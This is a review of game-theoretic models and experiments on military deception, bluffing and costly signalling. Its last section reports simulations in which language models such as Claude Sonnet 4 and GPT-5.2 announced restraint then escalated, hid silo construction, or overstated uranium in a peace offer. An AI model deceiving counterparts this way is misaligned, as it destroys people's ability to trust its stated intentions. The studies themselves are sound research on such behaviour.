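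Deception doubles the strike type's payoff relative to full information when suspicion is below 0.625, and adds nothing when suspicion is above that level. People who say that deception is worthwhile usually have this comparison in mind.

Silence, meaning that no state displays anything, is a harder benchmark for deception to beat. At q = 0.4 the strike type would get 10 under silence, because the receiver would hold anyway and the strike type would not have to spend anything on disguise. At q = 0.8 it gets 4 either way. Deception beats silence only when q is between 0.5 and 0.625. The receiver learns nothing from the display, but the display takes 2 units away from the drones, and the receiver will tolerate a smaller programme at a higher level of suspicion. At q = 0.6 even the receiver prefers the deceptive displays, because its average loss is 4.8, compared with 5.4 under silence.

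However, a strike type may not be free to stay silent. If silence is added to the worked example as a third, costless display, two equilibria pass the intuitive criterion at q = 0.4. In one, every sender is silent and the receiver holds. In the other, every sender displays support, and the receiver would take silence as a sign of a strike type and counter-build. Which equilibrium applies depends on what states normally do. Where most governments publish something about their military AI, a strike type may have to deceive because silence would reveal its type.

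When q is below 0.625, credulity makes no difference, because a rational receiver also holds. At q = 0.8, credulity doubles the strike type's payoff, and the credulous receiver loses 6.4, more than it would lose by ignoring displays and always counter-building.

The possibility of deception can also hurt senders as a group. At q = 0.8 the average sender gets 4.2 in equilibrium and would get 5.2 if receivers could see every programme. At q = 0.4 the average sender does better in equilibrium, getting 9.2 rather than 7.6. So a government that does not know what its successors will fund might favour openness when rivals are suspicious and oppose it when they are trusting.

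### Free messages and rational rivals

The gain disappears more completely when messages are free and the two sides want opposite things. If a message changed the receiver's response and all types of sender preferred the same response, they would all send the message that produced it, and the message would no longer distinguish them. Sobel concludes more generally that free messages can influence the receiver only if different types want different responses.

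In the worked example, both types want the receiver to hold. When k = 0, the receiver therefore makes the same choice after every display it sees in equilibrium, holding if q is below 0.5 and counter-building if q is above 0.5. The payoffs are the same as in the "no displays" row, so a strike type gains no more by lying than by staying silent.

This is a problem for a theory of deception, because people at war do lie and sometimes succeed. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, called lying to enemies and competitors important but hard to explain with standard methods, which assume that everyone correctly anticipates how everyone else behaves. The problem can be solved in at least two ways, each of which changes a different part of the model.

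### Rivals who reason imperfectly

Crawford's answer was to let some players be naive. A rational receiver then cannot ignore the messages, because the sender may be naive. Rational receivers can be fooled, but Crawford (2003) found that in some leading cases rational players exploit the naive ones without being fooled themselves.

A small change to the worked example shows part of the effect, though only for receivers. Let q = 0.8, and let a share g of receivers believe whatever they see. The sender doesn't know which kind of receiver it faces. If all strike types display support, the rational receivers counter-build and the credulous ones hold, so a disguise is worth 8g + 3.2(1 − g) on average, which is more than 4 when g exceeds one sixth.

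If fewer than one sixth of receivers are credulous, they do not help the deceiver. The rational receivers counter-build slightly more often, which keeps the overall rate at 83% and the strike types' payoff at 4. Above one sixth, the rational receivers already counter-build every time and cannot compensate further, so every strike type finds deception worthwhile. If half of all receivers are credulous, a strike type's payoff is 5.6.

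The deception harms the credulous receivers, who lose 6.4 each. The rational receivers lose 5.56, slightly less than the 5.6 they would lose if they knew every sender's type, because strike types spend part of their budgets on fooling the credulous ones. How many governments, if any, are credulous in this way is an empirical question.

### Rivals who see imperfectly

Hendricks and McAfee kept all the players rational but gave the receiver imperfect information. In their model, the defender has reason to heed an imperfect sign of where the attacker's forces are going, so the attacker has reason to distort it.

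How the attacker distorts his allocation of forces depends on how accurately the defender can observe it. Hendricks and McAfee draw the dividing line at p(x) = x, where the probability that the signal points to a location equals the share of forces sent there.

If observation is less accurate than that, even a small diversion makes the sign almost equally likely to point to either target. The attacker then feints every time, but sends most of his forces to the real target. Hendricks and McAfee give the Normandy landings as an example.

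If observation is sharper, small feints are useless, because the defender can tell which place has the larger force. A large feint made every time would also fail, because the defender would learn to expect the attack where the smaller force is. The attacker therefore has to be unpredictable. Sometimes he sends everything to the real target, and sometimes he sends more than half of his forces to the other place and attacks with the rest.

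The value of this is easiest to see for an attacker who cares about only one of the places and whose payoff is his force there minus the defender's. Each side has one unit of force. If the defender knew the target, he would match the attacker's force there and the attacker would get 0. As observation becomes very blurry, the attacker's payoff approaches ½, because he can send almost everything to the target while the defender splits his force evenly. As observation becomes very sharp, the attacker's payoff approaches ¼, because the defender sends ¾ of his force wherever the sign points. An open attack then pits 1 against ¾ at the target, and a feint leaves about ½ against ¼. An attacker on the dividing line gets 0.

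So when observation is noisy, an attacker can again gain by deceiving a fully rational rival. But an attacker who could move in complete secrecy would also get ½, since a cautious defender with no information would divide its forces equally. The feint is therefore useful as a substitute for secrecy when an attacker cannot prepare without being noticed.

In this model, once observation is past the dividing line, improving it further helps the attacker, because he can produce a convincing false sign with a smaller diversion. A government that buys more satellites to watch a rival's test ranges might therefore make large feints more profitable. This result does not carry over directly to the worked example, which is about hiding a threat rather than feinting.

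### Strong states that pretend to be weak

In most models of international crises, irresolute states bluff that they are ready to fight. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) identifies conditions under which the most resolved states imitate the least resolved ones.

His model has two states, a deterrer and a target. The deterrer wants the target not to take some step, and can threaten war at no cost. The target then decides whether to take the step and whether to prepare for war, for instance by arming, mobilising or finding allies. After that, either state may attack. Each knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's. A threat may persuade the target to give way, but it may also lead it to prepare, and a prepared target may go to war itself.

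Threats are risky, so irresolute states do not always make them, and this is enough for free messages to carry information between adversaries. This meets Sobel's condition that different types want different responses. In Trager's numerical example, the target initially believes there is a 14% chance that the deterrer would fight over the issue. That estimate rises to 31% after a threat and falls to zero without one. The target gives way 66% of the time after a threat and never without one.

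The most resolved states may prefer to hide their intentions. In the same example, the deterrer would win a war half the time against an unprepared target but only 30% of the time against a prepared one. If the target is unlikely to give way, a threat mostly produces a better-prepared enemy. Trager found that when he made the target more likely to be resolved, the deterrers fell into four groups. The most resolved made no threat and attacked by surprise. The next group made threats and would have carried them out. Less resolved states made threats but would not have carried them out, and the least resolved made no threat and stayed at peace. In one such case, a threat raised the target's estimate from 14% to 49%, but silence lowered it only to 13%, because both the most and the least resolved deterrers now stayed silent.

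Trager illustrates this with Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. If Israel had first threatened to bomb the reactor unless construction stopped, he reasons, Iraq would probably have mobilised its air defences instead of complying. Israel would then have had to accept the reactor or fight a prepared opponent.

The counter-build in the worked example plays the same part as the target's preparations do here, but the example leaves out the concession. A strike type there gains nothing from openness except what it would have spent on the disguise. If the receiver could also give way, for instance over a disputed border, some strike types might prefer to show their drones and win the concession. Concealment would then appeal most to states that were ready to use the drones and expected their rival to arm rather than yield.

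A deterrer that hides how serious its threat is can still lose by the deception. It has to guess how the target would react, and sometimes the target would have given way if it had known that the threat was serious. Trager calls the result a "diplomatically avoidable war", in which the deterrer catches the target unprepared but is fighting for something that a credible threat would have won.

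## Adding budgets: how scarce money changes the gain from deception

So far, the sender in the worked example has had a budget of 10, which leaves a disguised strike type 8 units to spend on its drones. Changing the budget changes how much harm a strike programme can do and what share of the budget goes on the disguise. We keep q at 0.4 and assume both sides know the budget, b, so the receiver is unsure only about what the money buys.

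### Three ranges of budget

When a strike type hides nothing, the receiver loses b if it holds and 0.4b + 3 if it counter-builds. Counter-building saves 0.6b and costs 3, so it is worthwhile only if b is above 5. If b is below 5, the receiver doesn't counter-build even against an open strike programme. The strike type then keeps the full value of its budget, and a disguise would waste 2 units.

When its budget b is above 5, an open strike type faces a counter-build and gets 0.4b. If the receiver holds, a disguised strike type gets b − 2, which is more than 0.4b whenever b is above 3⅓. Every strike type with a budget above 5 therefore does better with the disguise, as long as the receiver holds.

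It works if the receiver holds when both types display support. Four in ten of those displays hide b − 2 units of drones, so a counter-build saves 0.4 × 0.6 × (b − 2) on average. The receiver holds as long as

0.24(b − 2) ≤ 3, or b ≤ 14.5.

When b is above 14.5, the equilibrium is semi-separating, as it was for high suspicion at b = 10. The receiver is indifferent between counter-building and not counter-building in response to a support display only if the probability that it comes from a strike type is 5/(b − 2). Strike types therefore disguise themselves with probability 7.5/(b − 7). The receiver counter-builds against just enough support displays to reduce a disguised strike type's payoff to 0.4b, the same as it would get by being open.

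| Budget b | Strike type's payoff if the receiver knows its type | Strike type's payoff in equilibrium | Support type's payoff in equilibrium | Strike types that deceive | Support displays that meet a counter-build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 14 | 5.6 | 12 | 14 | 100% | 0% |
| 16 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 83% | 90% |
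| 20 | 8 | 8 | 8.9 | 58% | 93% |
| 32 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 30% | 96% |

In the middle range, the strike type gains 0.6b − 2 from deception. This gain rises from 1 at a budget of 5 to 6.7 at 14.5, partly because the fixed cost of the disguise takes a smaller share of a larger budget. Just above 14.5, the gain disappears and the strike type's payoff drops from 12.5 to 5.8. The payoff does not reach 12.5 again until the budget is 31.25, so a state with a known budget of 20 would do better with 14.

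When the budget is between 5 and 7, as with the most expensive disguises at b = 10, the disguised programme is too small to justify a counter-build, whatever the receiver believes. The strike type could then do better by publicly cutting its budget to 5 and spending all of it on drones.

The upper limit, 2 + 5/q, depends on suspicion. It is 27 when q is 0.2 and 8.25 when q is 0.8. The lower limit stays at 5 because it applies when the receiver already knows the sender's type.

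Both limits also depend on the strong assumption that a counter-build costs 3 and removes 60% of a programme of any size. If it instead cost 0.3b, where b is the sender's budget, then at q = 0.4 the receiver would counter every open strike programme but never a support display that both types make. The sender would then gain from deception at every budget above 3⅓.

Countering a very large programme may also be futile. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, modelled a defender who does not know how much an attacker can spend. In his model, defence spending rises with the attacker's resources and then falls, and the defender may not defend at all against a rich enough attacker. If receivers behaved like this, a state would gain as little from hiding the largest strike programmes as from hiding the smallest.

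### A rival that cannot counter everything

The receiver's money can be scarce too. A receiver with less than 3 to spend cannot counter-build, so no strike type needs a disguise. A receiver that can afford only some counter-builds has a harder problem.

Suppose the receiver faces two senders, each with a budget of 10 and a 0.8 probability of being a strike type. If the receiver had 6 to spend, it could deal with each sender separately, and strike types would get 4 whether they deceived or not. But it has only 3, enough to counter one sender. If both display support, it picks one at random, so a disguised strike type gets 8 half the time and 3.2 the other half, or 5.6 on average. A strike type that displayed its drones openly beside a sender displaying support would attract the only counter-build and get 4. Every strike type therefore disguises itself and gains 1.6, whereas at the same level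 of suspicion it would gain nothing by deceiving a receiver with 6 to spend.

The receiver spends 3 in either case, and the display affects only which programme it spends the money on. Some of the harm from deception falls on the other sender. An honest support type gets 10 when the other sender is an open strike type, because the receiver counters the strike type, but only 7 on average when the strike type is disguised. Hendricks and McAfee's feints depend on the same scarcity, since a defender with a fixed force can strengthen one place only by weakening another.

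### What visible spending gives away

In the worked example, the display and the programme are separate, but rivals can often see the spending itself and learn from it. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) studies a defender who must protect two sites before an attacker decides where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable the first site is. Spending more on a vulnerable site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the vulnerability to the attacker and so make an attack more likely.

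An example with made-up figures shows the difficulty. Without guards, an attack on the first site succeeds 80% of the time if the site is weak and 20% if it is sound, and an attack on the second site succeeds 65% of the time. The attacker thinks the first site is equally likely to be weak or sound. The defender has one team of guards, which lowers the chance of success by 10 points at the site it guards. Suppose defenders with a weak first site guarded it and the others guarded the second site. The attacker would infer from guards at the first site that it was weak, attack it, and succeed 70% of the time. A defender with a weak first site would therefore do better to guard the second, as if the first were sound, because the attacker would then attack the second site and succeed only 55% of the time.

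If every defender guards the second site, the attacker can't tell from the guards whether the first is weak. It expects a 50% chance of success at the first site, so it still prefers to attack the second. Leaving a weak first site unguarded therefore helps to conceal its weakness.

Powell found that defenders generally pool like this when an extra guard does no more good at a weak site than at a sound one. If an extra guard does much more good at the weak site, protecting it may be worth more than hiding its weakness. A state with a fragile military supply network faces this choice whenever its published budget includes money for securing the network.

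Zhuang and colleagues interpret Powell's pooling as a form of secrecy. The defender doesn't have to display anything false, but to keep the secret it must leave the weak site less protected than it would otherwise choose.

Making its spending public can also help a defender. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) models a defender that is unsure which targets the attacker values and an attacker that sees how the defender has spent its money. Strengthening one location makes attacks on the others more likely, and the defender uses this to steer the attacker, sometimes by leaving a location undefended. It prefers the attacker to see its spending, because hidden defences would not affect the attacker's choice of target. Unlike Powell's defender, it has no secret weakness that its spending could reveal.

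### When a false announcement survives

Zhuang and Bier (2010), in *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation*, reviewed why a defender might prefer secrecy or deception to disclosure. Their earlier one-period model suggested that the defender should tell the truth if honesty is the cheapest policy and the attacker knows everything about the defender except its current spending. The defender may gain from secrecy or deception if it also has other private information, such as its costs.

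Zhuang and colleagues extended that model to several periods and solved examples by computer. In one example, a successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker. Police patrols limit its chance of success to one in three, and newly built capital defences limit it to one in two. Nine defenders in ten can pay for patrols easily. For the tenth, patrols carry an extra cost of 4, perhaps because its voters dislike them, while falsely announcing patrols costs 2.

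Suppose an attack costs 8. The attacker would attack capital defences, where it expects to win 10, but not patrols, where it expects only 6.7. When a defender announces patrols, the attacker expects 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10, or about 7, so it stays away. The one defender in ten that cannot afford patrols therefore builds capital defences, announces patrols and saves money.

The attacker always attacks if an attack costs only 4 and never attacks if it costs 10, so a false announcement makes no difference in either case. Deception is useful only at costs in between, where the announcement can change the attacker's decision. The worked example has a similar middle range of budgets, because the receiver ignores small strike programmes and, when budgets are large, counter-builds against most support displays.

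Deception can last longer than one period if the attacker never learns what the defender spent. With an attack cost of 9, the tenth defender deceives in both periods of a two-period game.

Some strong defenders in these examples also use silence to distinguish themselves from weak ones. When only the defender knows how well its patrols work, and an attack costs 6, strong defenders say nothing even though silence costs more than telling the truth. Weak defenders copy them a third of the time. A rival could therefore be wrong to treat every closed programme as a sign of weakness.

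These results are examples rather than general theorems. When a game had several equilibria, Zhuang and colleagues kept those with the highest total payoff for both sides, and they concede that this choice may be unrealistic between adversaries.

### Bluffing about the size of a budget

The budget has been public in every version of the worked example, but Paarporn and Brown make it the hidden information. The sender signals "high" or "low", the rival decides how many units of force to buy, and the two then compete for a prize in a General Lotto game.

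In this kind of game a side's total force has to stay within its budget only on average, which makes the payoffs simple. If the prize is worth 1, the sender has A units and the rival has B, the sender's expected share of the prize is

- A/(2B) if A is no larger than B,
- 1 − B/(2A) if A is larger than B.

In one example, the sender's budget is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.5, and each unit costs 0.5. If the rival knew that the budget was 1.2, each of its first units would win it 1/(2 × 1.2), or about 0.42, of the prize but cost 0.5, so it would buy nothing and the sender would take the whole prize. If the rival knew that the budget was 0.5, it would buy about 0.71 units and leave the sender with 0.35 of the prize.

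In this example, a rival that is unsure of the budget decides how much to buy based on the average it expects. It buys nothing if that average is at least 1. Without any signal, the average is 0.85, so the rival buys about 0.92 units and the sender gets 0.46 on average.

Now suppose strong senders always say "high" and weak ones say it 40% of the time. Of 100 senders, 50 are strong and 50 weak, and 20 of the weak ones claim to be strong. The 70 senders who say "high" have 50 × 1.2 + 20 × 0.5 = 70 units in total, an average of exactly 1. The rival buys nothing when it hears "high", even though it knows that two in seven of these senders are bluffing. This is the sender's best policy, because the rival would start buying if weak senders bluffed any more often.

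| Weak sender says "high" | Strong sender's payoff | Weak sender's payoff | Sender's average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 40% of the time | 1 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 41% of the time | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Always (the same as no signal) | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

If the sender bluffs one percentage point more often, the average budget falls below 1. The rival then buys about one unit of force after every "high" signal, and the sender loses its whole advantage. Paarporn and Brown also point out that small changes in the game's parameters can change the payoffs sharply, so a real government would be wise to bluff less than the formula allows.

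The rival does slightly better under the 40% policy than with no signal, because it doesn't buy force to use against strong senders. It would do even better if weak senders never bluffed.

Signals help only when the price of force is in a middle range, which is about 0.42 to 0.59 with these budgets and equal odds. If force is cheaper, the rival buys plenty of it whatever the signal. If force is more expensive, the rival buys none even without a signal.

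Paarporn and Brown found that signalling can nearly double the sender's payoff when the sender is almost certainly strong and the price is just high enough for the rival to give up against a sender known to be strong. Without a signal, the small chance that the sender is weak keeps the rival in the contest, and the sender gets about half the prize instead of nearly all of it. But at that price the best policy is complete honesty, so the doubling comes from proving strength. In the case above, honesty raises the average payoff from 0.46 to 0.68, and bluffing adds another 0.13.

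Paarporn and Brown assume that a strong sender always says "high", though they report that their calculations point to the same policy without this assumption. The assumption suits a game in which the rival gives up completely against a strong opponent. In Slantchev's and Trager's models, strong states hide their strength because their rivals would prepare for war rather than give up.

### A promise to bluff only so often

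The 40% policy works only if the sender chooses it before learning its budget, announces it and keeps to it. A sender that then learned it was weak would want to break the promise and say "high" every time, because "high" earns it 1 and "low" earns it 0.35. A rival that expected this would learn nothing from the signal, and the sender's average would fall back to 0.46.

In the worked example, the sender also does worse because it cannot commit to deceiving less often. With b = 20 and q = 0.4, 58% of strike types display support in equilibrium, and the receiver counter-builds against 93% of support displays because strike types would otherwise deceive more often. If the sender could commit in advance to deceiving just under 58% of the time, the receiver would hold after every support display. The average payoff across both types of sender would rise from about 8.5 to 17.5, while the receiver's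 average loss would stay at about 6. Almost all of the sender's gain would come from avoiding counter-builds.

*On the Price of Transparency* (Li and Zhu, 2023) compares senders that announce their rule for choosing signals with senders that keep it private. Announcing the rule never lowers the sender's payoff. In some games, a sender that keeps its rule private gets only a tiny fraction of what it would get by announcing it. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the payoff is the same either way. Announcing can help because it reassures the rival that lies will not become more frequent, even though it also tells the rival how often to expect them.

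States can rarely make such a commitment. A rival sees a few displays and cannot check whether the state bluffs 40% of the time or always. The officials who choose a display usually know what the ministry has bought. A state that stages displays for many years might build a record, but only if rivals eventually learn which displays were false. Paarporn and Brown's figures are therefore better read as an upper limit on the gain from bluffing than as a forecast.

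### Decoys that use up the budget

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* removes the separate display. A defender knows which of several sites is real and has one unit of resources to spend at each step. An attacker watches every allocation while moving across a map towards the site it thinks is real. Deception uses up the budget because resources spent on a decoy can't go to the real site.

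The main example has two sites on a four-by-four grid. The attacker initially believes that site A is real with probability 0.2 and site B with probability 0.8. Until the attacker reaches either site, the defender gains one point for each step in which it funds the real one. It loses 25 points if the attacker reaches the real site.

At the first step, the defender funds A 71% of the time if A is real and 16% of the time if B is real. An attacker who sees money go to A therefore raises its estimate that A is real from 20% to 53%. In the play the paper follows, the defender then keeps funding A whichever site is real, so the attacker learns nothing more. Where the routes divide, that 53% estimate makes the two sites equally attractive to the attacker. By then, a defender whose real site is B has spent several units on a decoy to create that doubt.

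The defender's expected score is −16.68, which is 19% better than the −20.6 it would get if the attacker knew the real site. A defender who always funded the real site would also score −16.68 against this attacker. But an attacker who expected this would identify the real site from the first allocation and go straight there, lowering the defender's score to −20.6. Deception helps by keeping the attacker uncertain, even when the defender happens to be honest.

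The paper's main contribution is a way to calculate such strategies. Beliefs and strategies depend on each other, so the equations multiply unknown quantities and are hard to solve. The paper's method uses the joint probabilities of each type and sequence of moves as its unknowns. This turns the problem into a linear programme, in which the goal and constraints are weighted sums of those unknowns, and standard software can solve it without repeated guessing.

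The method assumes that only the defender has private information, that both sides know the initial probabilities, and that the attacker sees and remembers every allocation. The game must end after a fixed number of steps, and the size of the calculation can grow exponentially with that number. The game must also be zero-sum. A military rivalry usually isn't, because a counter-build can leave both sides worse off. The worked example isn't zero-sum either, so the method would not solve it without changes.

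## Testing the behavioural assumptions: experiments with people and language models

The results so far assume that senders deceive when they benefit from it, that receivers discount what they see, and that costs make signals credible. These assumptions are hard to test on real states because outsiders rarely learn what a government funded or how its rival interpreted the display. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the types and sets the payoffs, and so can tell who misled whom.

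### Do senders deceive when it pays?

When messages don't directly affect payoffs and the two sides want opposite things, the theory predicts that messages will carry no information. People in laboratory games are more honest than that, and receivers can usually learn something from their messages. But senders who earn money by being believed send more false messages, and receivers tend not to allow for this.

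In the worked example at q = 0.8, 42% of strike types disguise themselves in equilibrium. Up to 58% could therefore refuse to lie on principle without changing the outcome, because the others would disguise themselves often enough to keep the total at 42%. If more than 58% refused, the receiver would have no reason to counter-build against support displays, which would raise each remaining deceiver's payoff from 4 to 8.

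Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the case of a strike type hiding among support types. They paired 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University and collected 8,046 observations. Each game had two rounds, and in each one both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign player earned most when both cooperated, while a hostile player earned most by defecting against a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The best result in the second round paid $1. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2.

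A hostile player could therefore cooperate in the first round to win trust and defect in the second. Cooperating in the first round always cost the player a third of a dollar times the multiplier, or about 7 cents at the lowest stakes and 67 cents at the highest. It could earn the player at most 67 cents, by persuading the partner to cooperate in the second round instead of defecting.

Hostile players made more than 40% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and only about 15% at the highest. This fits the theory, which requires players to disguise themselves less as the stakes rise. But some hostile players still cooperated when they could at best break even by doing so, so kindness or confusion probably explains part of what looks like deception.

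### Do receivers believe costly signals?

Yoder and Haynes also paid players 50 cents for guessing their partner's type correctly and asked how confident they were. Cooperation raised trust more when the stakes were higher, so receivers took the cost of the signal into account, but they stayed more suspicious than the theory predicts.

The experiment tested a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which benign players can always find stakes that let them prove they are benign, however little they trust each other at first. The stakes have to be high enough to put off hostile players and low enough for benign ones to risk. Benign pairs cooperated most at middling stakes. But when each player had a one in three chance of being benign, benign pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time at those stakes. Under Kydd's model, they would never fail at two of those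 stakes.

In the worked example, a support type loses nothing until q reaches 0.625, and then its payoff halves. In the laboratory, benign pairs already cooperated less when the chance of a benign partner was one in two than when it was two in three. This suggests that honest senders start to suffer at a lower level of suspicion than in the example. Receivers probably differ in how much risk they will accept, which would make the payoff fall gradually instead of halving at a single threshold.

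Experiments on threats have had more mixed results. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Kai Quek gave some senders a stronger reason to fight than others. Those senders were more likely to send a costly signal, so the signal was informative. But receivers were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

The signal may have cost too little. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, varied the cost of a threat in a survey of 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry it out. Quek tested the four kinds of cost that Patell and Guest later used. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a threat that cost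 2 was no more convincing than one that cost nothing, while a threat that cost 10 was. Only a reducible cost, which X would get back by carrying out the threat, made the threat more convincing at 2.

The 2016 experiment also used a cost of 2, so its receivers may have ignored the signal for the same reason. But the later survey had twelve groups of about 140 people and could have missed a small effect. Country X also had no actual type, so there was no correct answer to reward, and the survey measured people's intuitions about credibility.

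Quek cites two other sets of survey experiments, by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, in which costly threats were more credible. In one set, an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did, which is some reason to take surveys of ordinary people seriously.

Receivers can also put too much trust in a signal that took effort to send. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, compared promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Receivers trusted the more laborious promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked receivers directly, they did not say they expected greater effort to mean greater honesty. A state that stages an elaborate logistics exercise might gain trust in the same way, even if a strike type could stage it just as easily.

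It also matters whether the signal is threatening or reassuring. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If governments react in the same way, a state could feign strength with a modest parade but would struggle to reassure anyone, even with an expensive one.

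A strike type that displays support could still succeed despite this bias. At q = 0.4 the receiver in the worked example holds without learning anything from the display, so the disguise works as long as it doesn't raise suspicion. At q = 0.8 the bias could matter. If receivers distrusted every support display and always counter-built, strike types would give up the disguise, and honest support types would get 4 instead of 5.

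### Announcements in a simulated nuclear crisis

Language models can play through longer crises than researchers could easily stage with students. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

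On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. It picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a score: 40 for large exercises, 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for nuclear war. He counted an announcement as matching the action if their scores were within 50 points. The win records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

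| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was more aggressive | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less aggressive | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average action score without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action score with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
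| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose. They matched 84% of its actions that scored below 200, but 27% of those between 200 and 500 and 40% of those above 500. In most of the mismatches at the higher levels, Claude acted more aggressively than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited that trust later. His shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), quotes Claude's reasoning that its rival expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

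That quotation is good evidence of an intention to mislead, but the percentages probably exaggerate the pattern. A model that announced exercises and launched a full-scale assault would be only 40 points out, which counts as a match. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, so being one step out counts as a mismatch. If Payne used the same margin at every level, matching was harder at high stakes. He also grouped turns by the action taken, and the most aggressive actions leave more room for a milder announcement.

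Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2, which was restrained and lost every game against other models when there was no deadline, but became much more aggressive and won six of eight games when there was one. Its rivals rated its resolve "highly credible" 67% of the time in games with deadlines, up from 43% in games without them. The deadline may not be the only cause, because those games also had different plots, including an imminent nuclear attack and an attempt to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot.

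In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then attacked. But on the turn it attacked, it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes scoring 725 and chose exactly that. The simulation, which sometimes adds accidental escalation to nuclear actions, then raised the score to 1,000.

The rival could not have used the warning anyway, because each model saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, when it also knew what the other had done. This timing is the main difference from a military display. A false announcement in Payne's game could not hide the current move, although past announcements could shape what the rival expected later. The simulation therefore tests how models manage a reputation more than whether they can disguise a programme.

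Receivers discounted unreliable senders to some extent. They rated Gemini's announcements highly credible 21% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude's and 52% for GPT-5.2's. But they did not adapt to Claude's tendency to understate its most aggressive moves, even though they could see its last five announcements and actions. They were better at judging a sender's overall honesty than at predicting when it would be dishonest.

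### Hiding a missile silo

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) comes closest to testing concealed investment. Two language models play a war game on a 13-by-7 grid, and each sees only the area around its own units and buildings. They spend credits on mines, military units and missile silos. A model can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or by launching a nuclear bomb. Launching requires a working silo, 25 units of uranium and knowledge of the enemy base's location. If both models launch on the same turn, both lose.

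A model never sees its opponent's uranium, and it sees an opponent's silo only if it has something of its own nearby. Tanks can destroy a silo, so a model has reason to hide its own. Each turn, a model may take up to three actions and send a short message, which the opponent reads on its next turn. The message is free and does not have to be true.

Ricci analysed 54 matches between 15 models, with 5,258 actions and 1,804 messages. A program classified the messages using fixed keyword lists, and Ricci compared each message with what its sender did that turn.

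| Action taken that turn | Turns on which the message announced it |
|---|---|
| Building a silo | 14% |
| Attacking | 22% |
| Producing a tank | 41% |
| Launching the bomb | 48% |

Nobody had told the models to conceal anything, but on 36% of the turns when a model built a silo, its message was calm or about the economy, such as "peaceful development continues".

The comparison with launches is weak, as Ricci notes, because a model that has just launched the bomb has little else worth reporting. Tanks are a better comparison, since producing one is as routine as building a silo. The prompt for these matches advised models to push tanks into enemy territory, which might have made them mention tanks more, but they announced fighters, which the advice did not mention, about as often as tanks.

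Ricci does not claim to prove that the models hid their silos on purpose. A model that takes three actions and writes only one or two sentences may simply leave an action out. The prompt also described uranium as secret, in capital letters, which might have discouraged models from mentioning anything nuclear. Word searches make mistakes too. Ricci's program, which also looked for threats and boasts, would count "controlled" as one of these because the word contains "roll".

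Even deliberate silence about a silo may not have deceived opponents. The models built 112 silos in 54 matches, about two per match, and 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch, so an opponent that understood the game would expect a silo whatever messages it received. In the worked example, this corresponds to a q close to 1, where the strike type gains nothing from deception. Ricci did not compare how models fared after hiding a silo with how they fared after announcing one, so the benchmark cannot show whether concealment helped.

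The models accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of 14 peace proposals, though a model may refuse an offer without disbelieving the message that comes with it. The one accepted peace proposal came with a small exaggeration. DeepSeek V4 Pro offered a draw, writing that it had 25 units of uranium and a working silo. It had 24 units, one too few to launch. Its opponent, GLM 5.2, had 11 units and accepted.

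### From players to governments

Experiments with students playing for a few dollars can test whether people follow the logic of a game when the rules are clear and the odds are known. If benign players cannot reassure each other under these conditions, governments with poorer information may find it at least as hard. Success is harder to generalise, because governments have more time, more advisers and much more to lose.

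These experiments also leave out legislatures and intelligence services, which would probably make deception harder. A defence ministry may have to explain its spending to legislators, whose questions can expose a false display, and a rival state can use its intelligence service to check what it is shown. Secret budgets and intelligence errors could weaken these checks.

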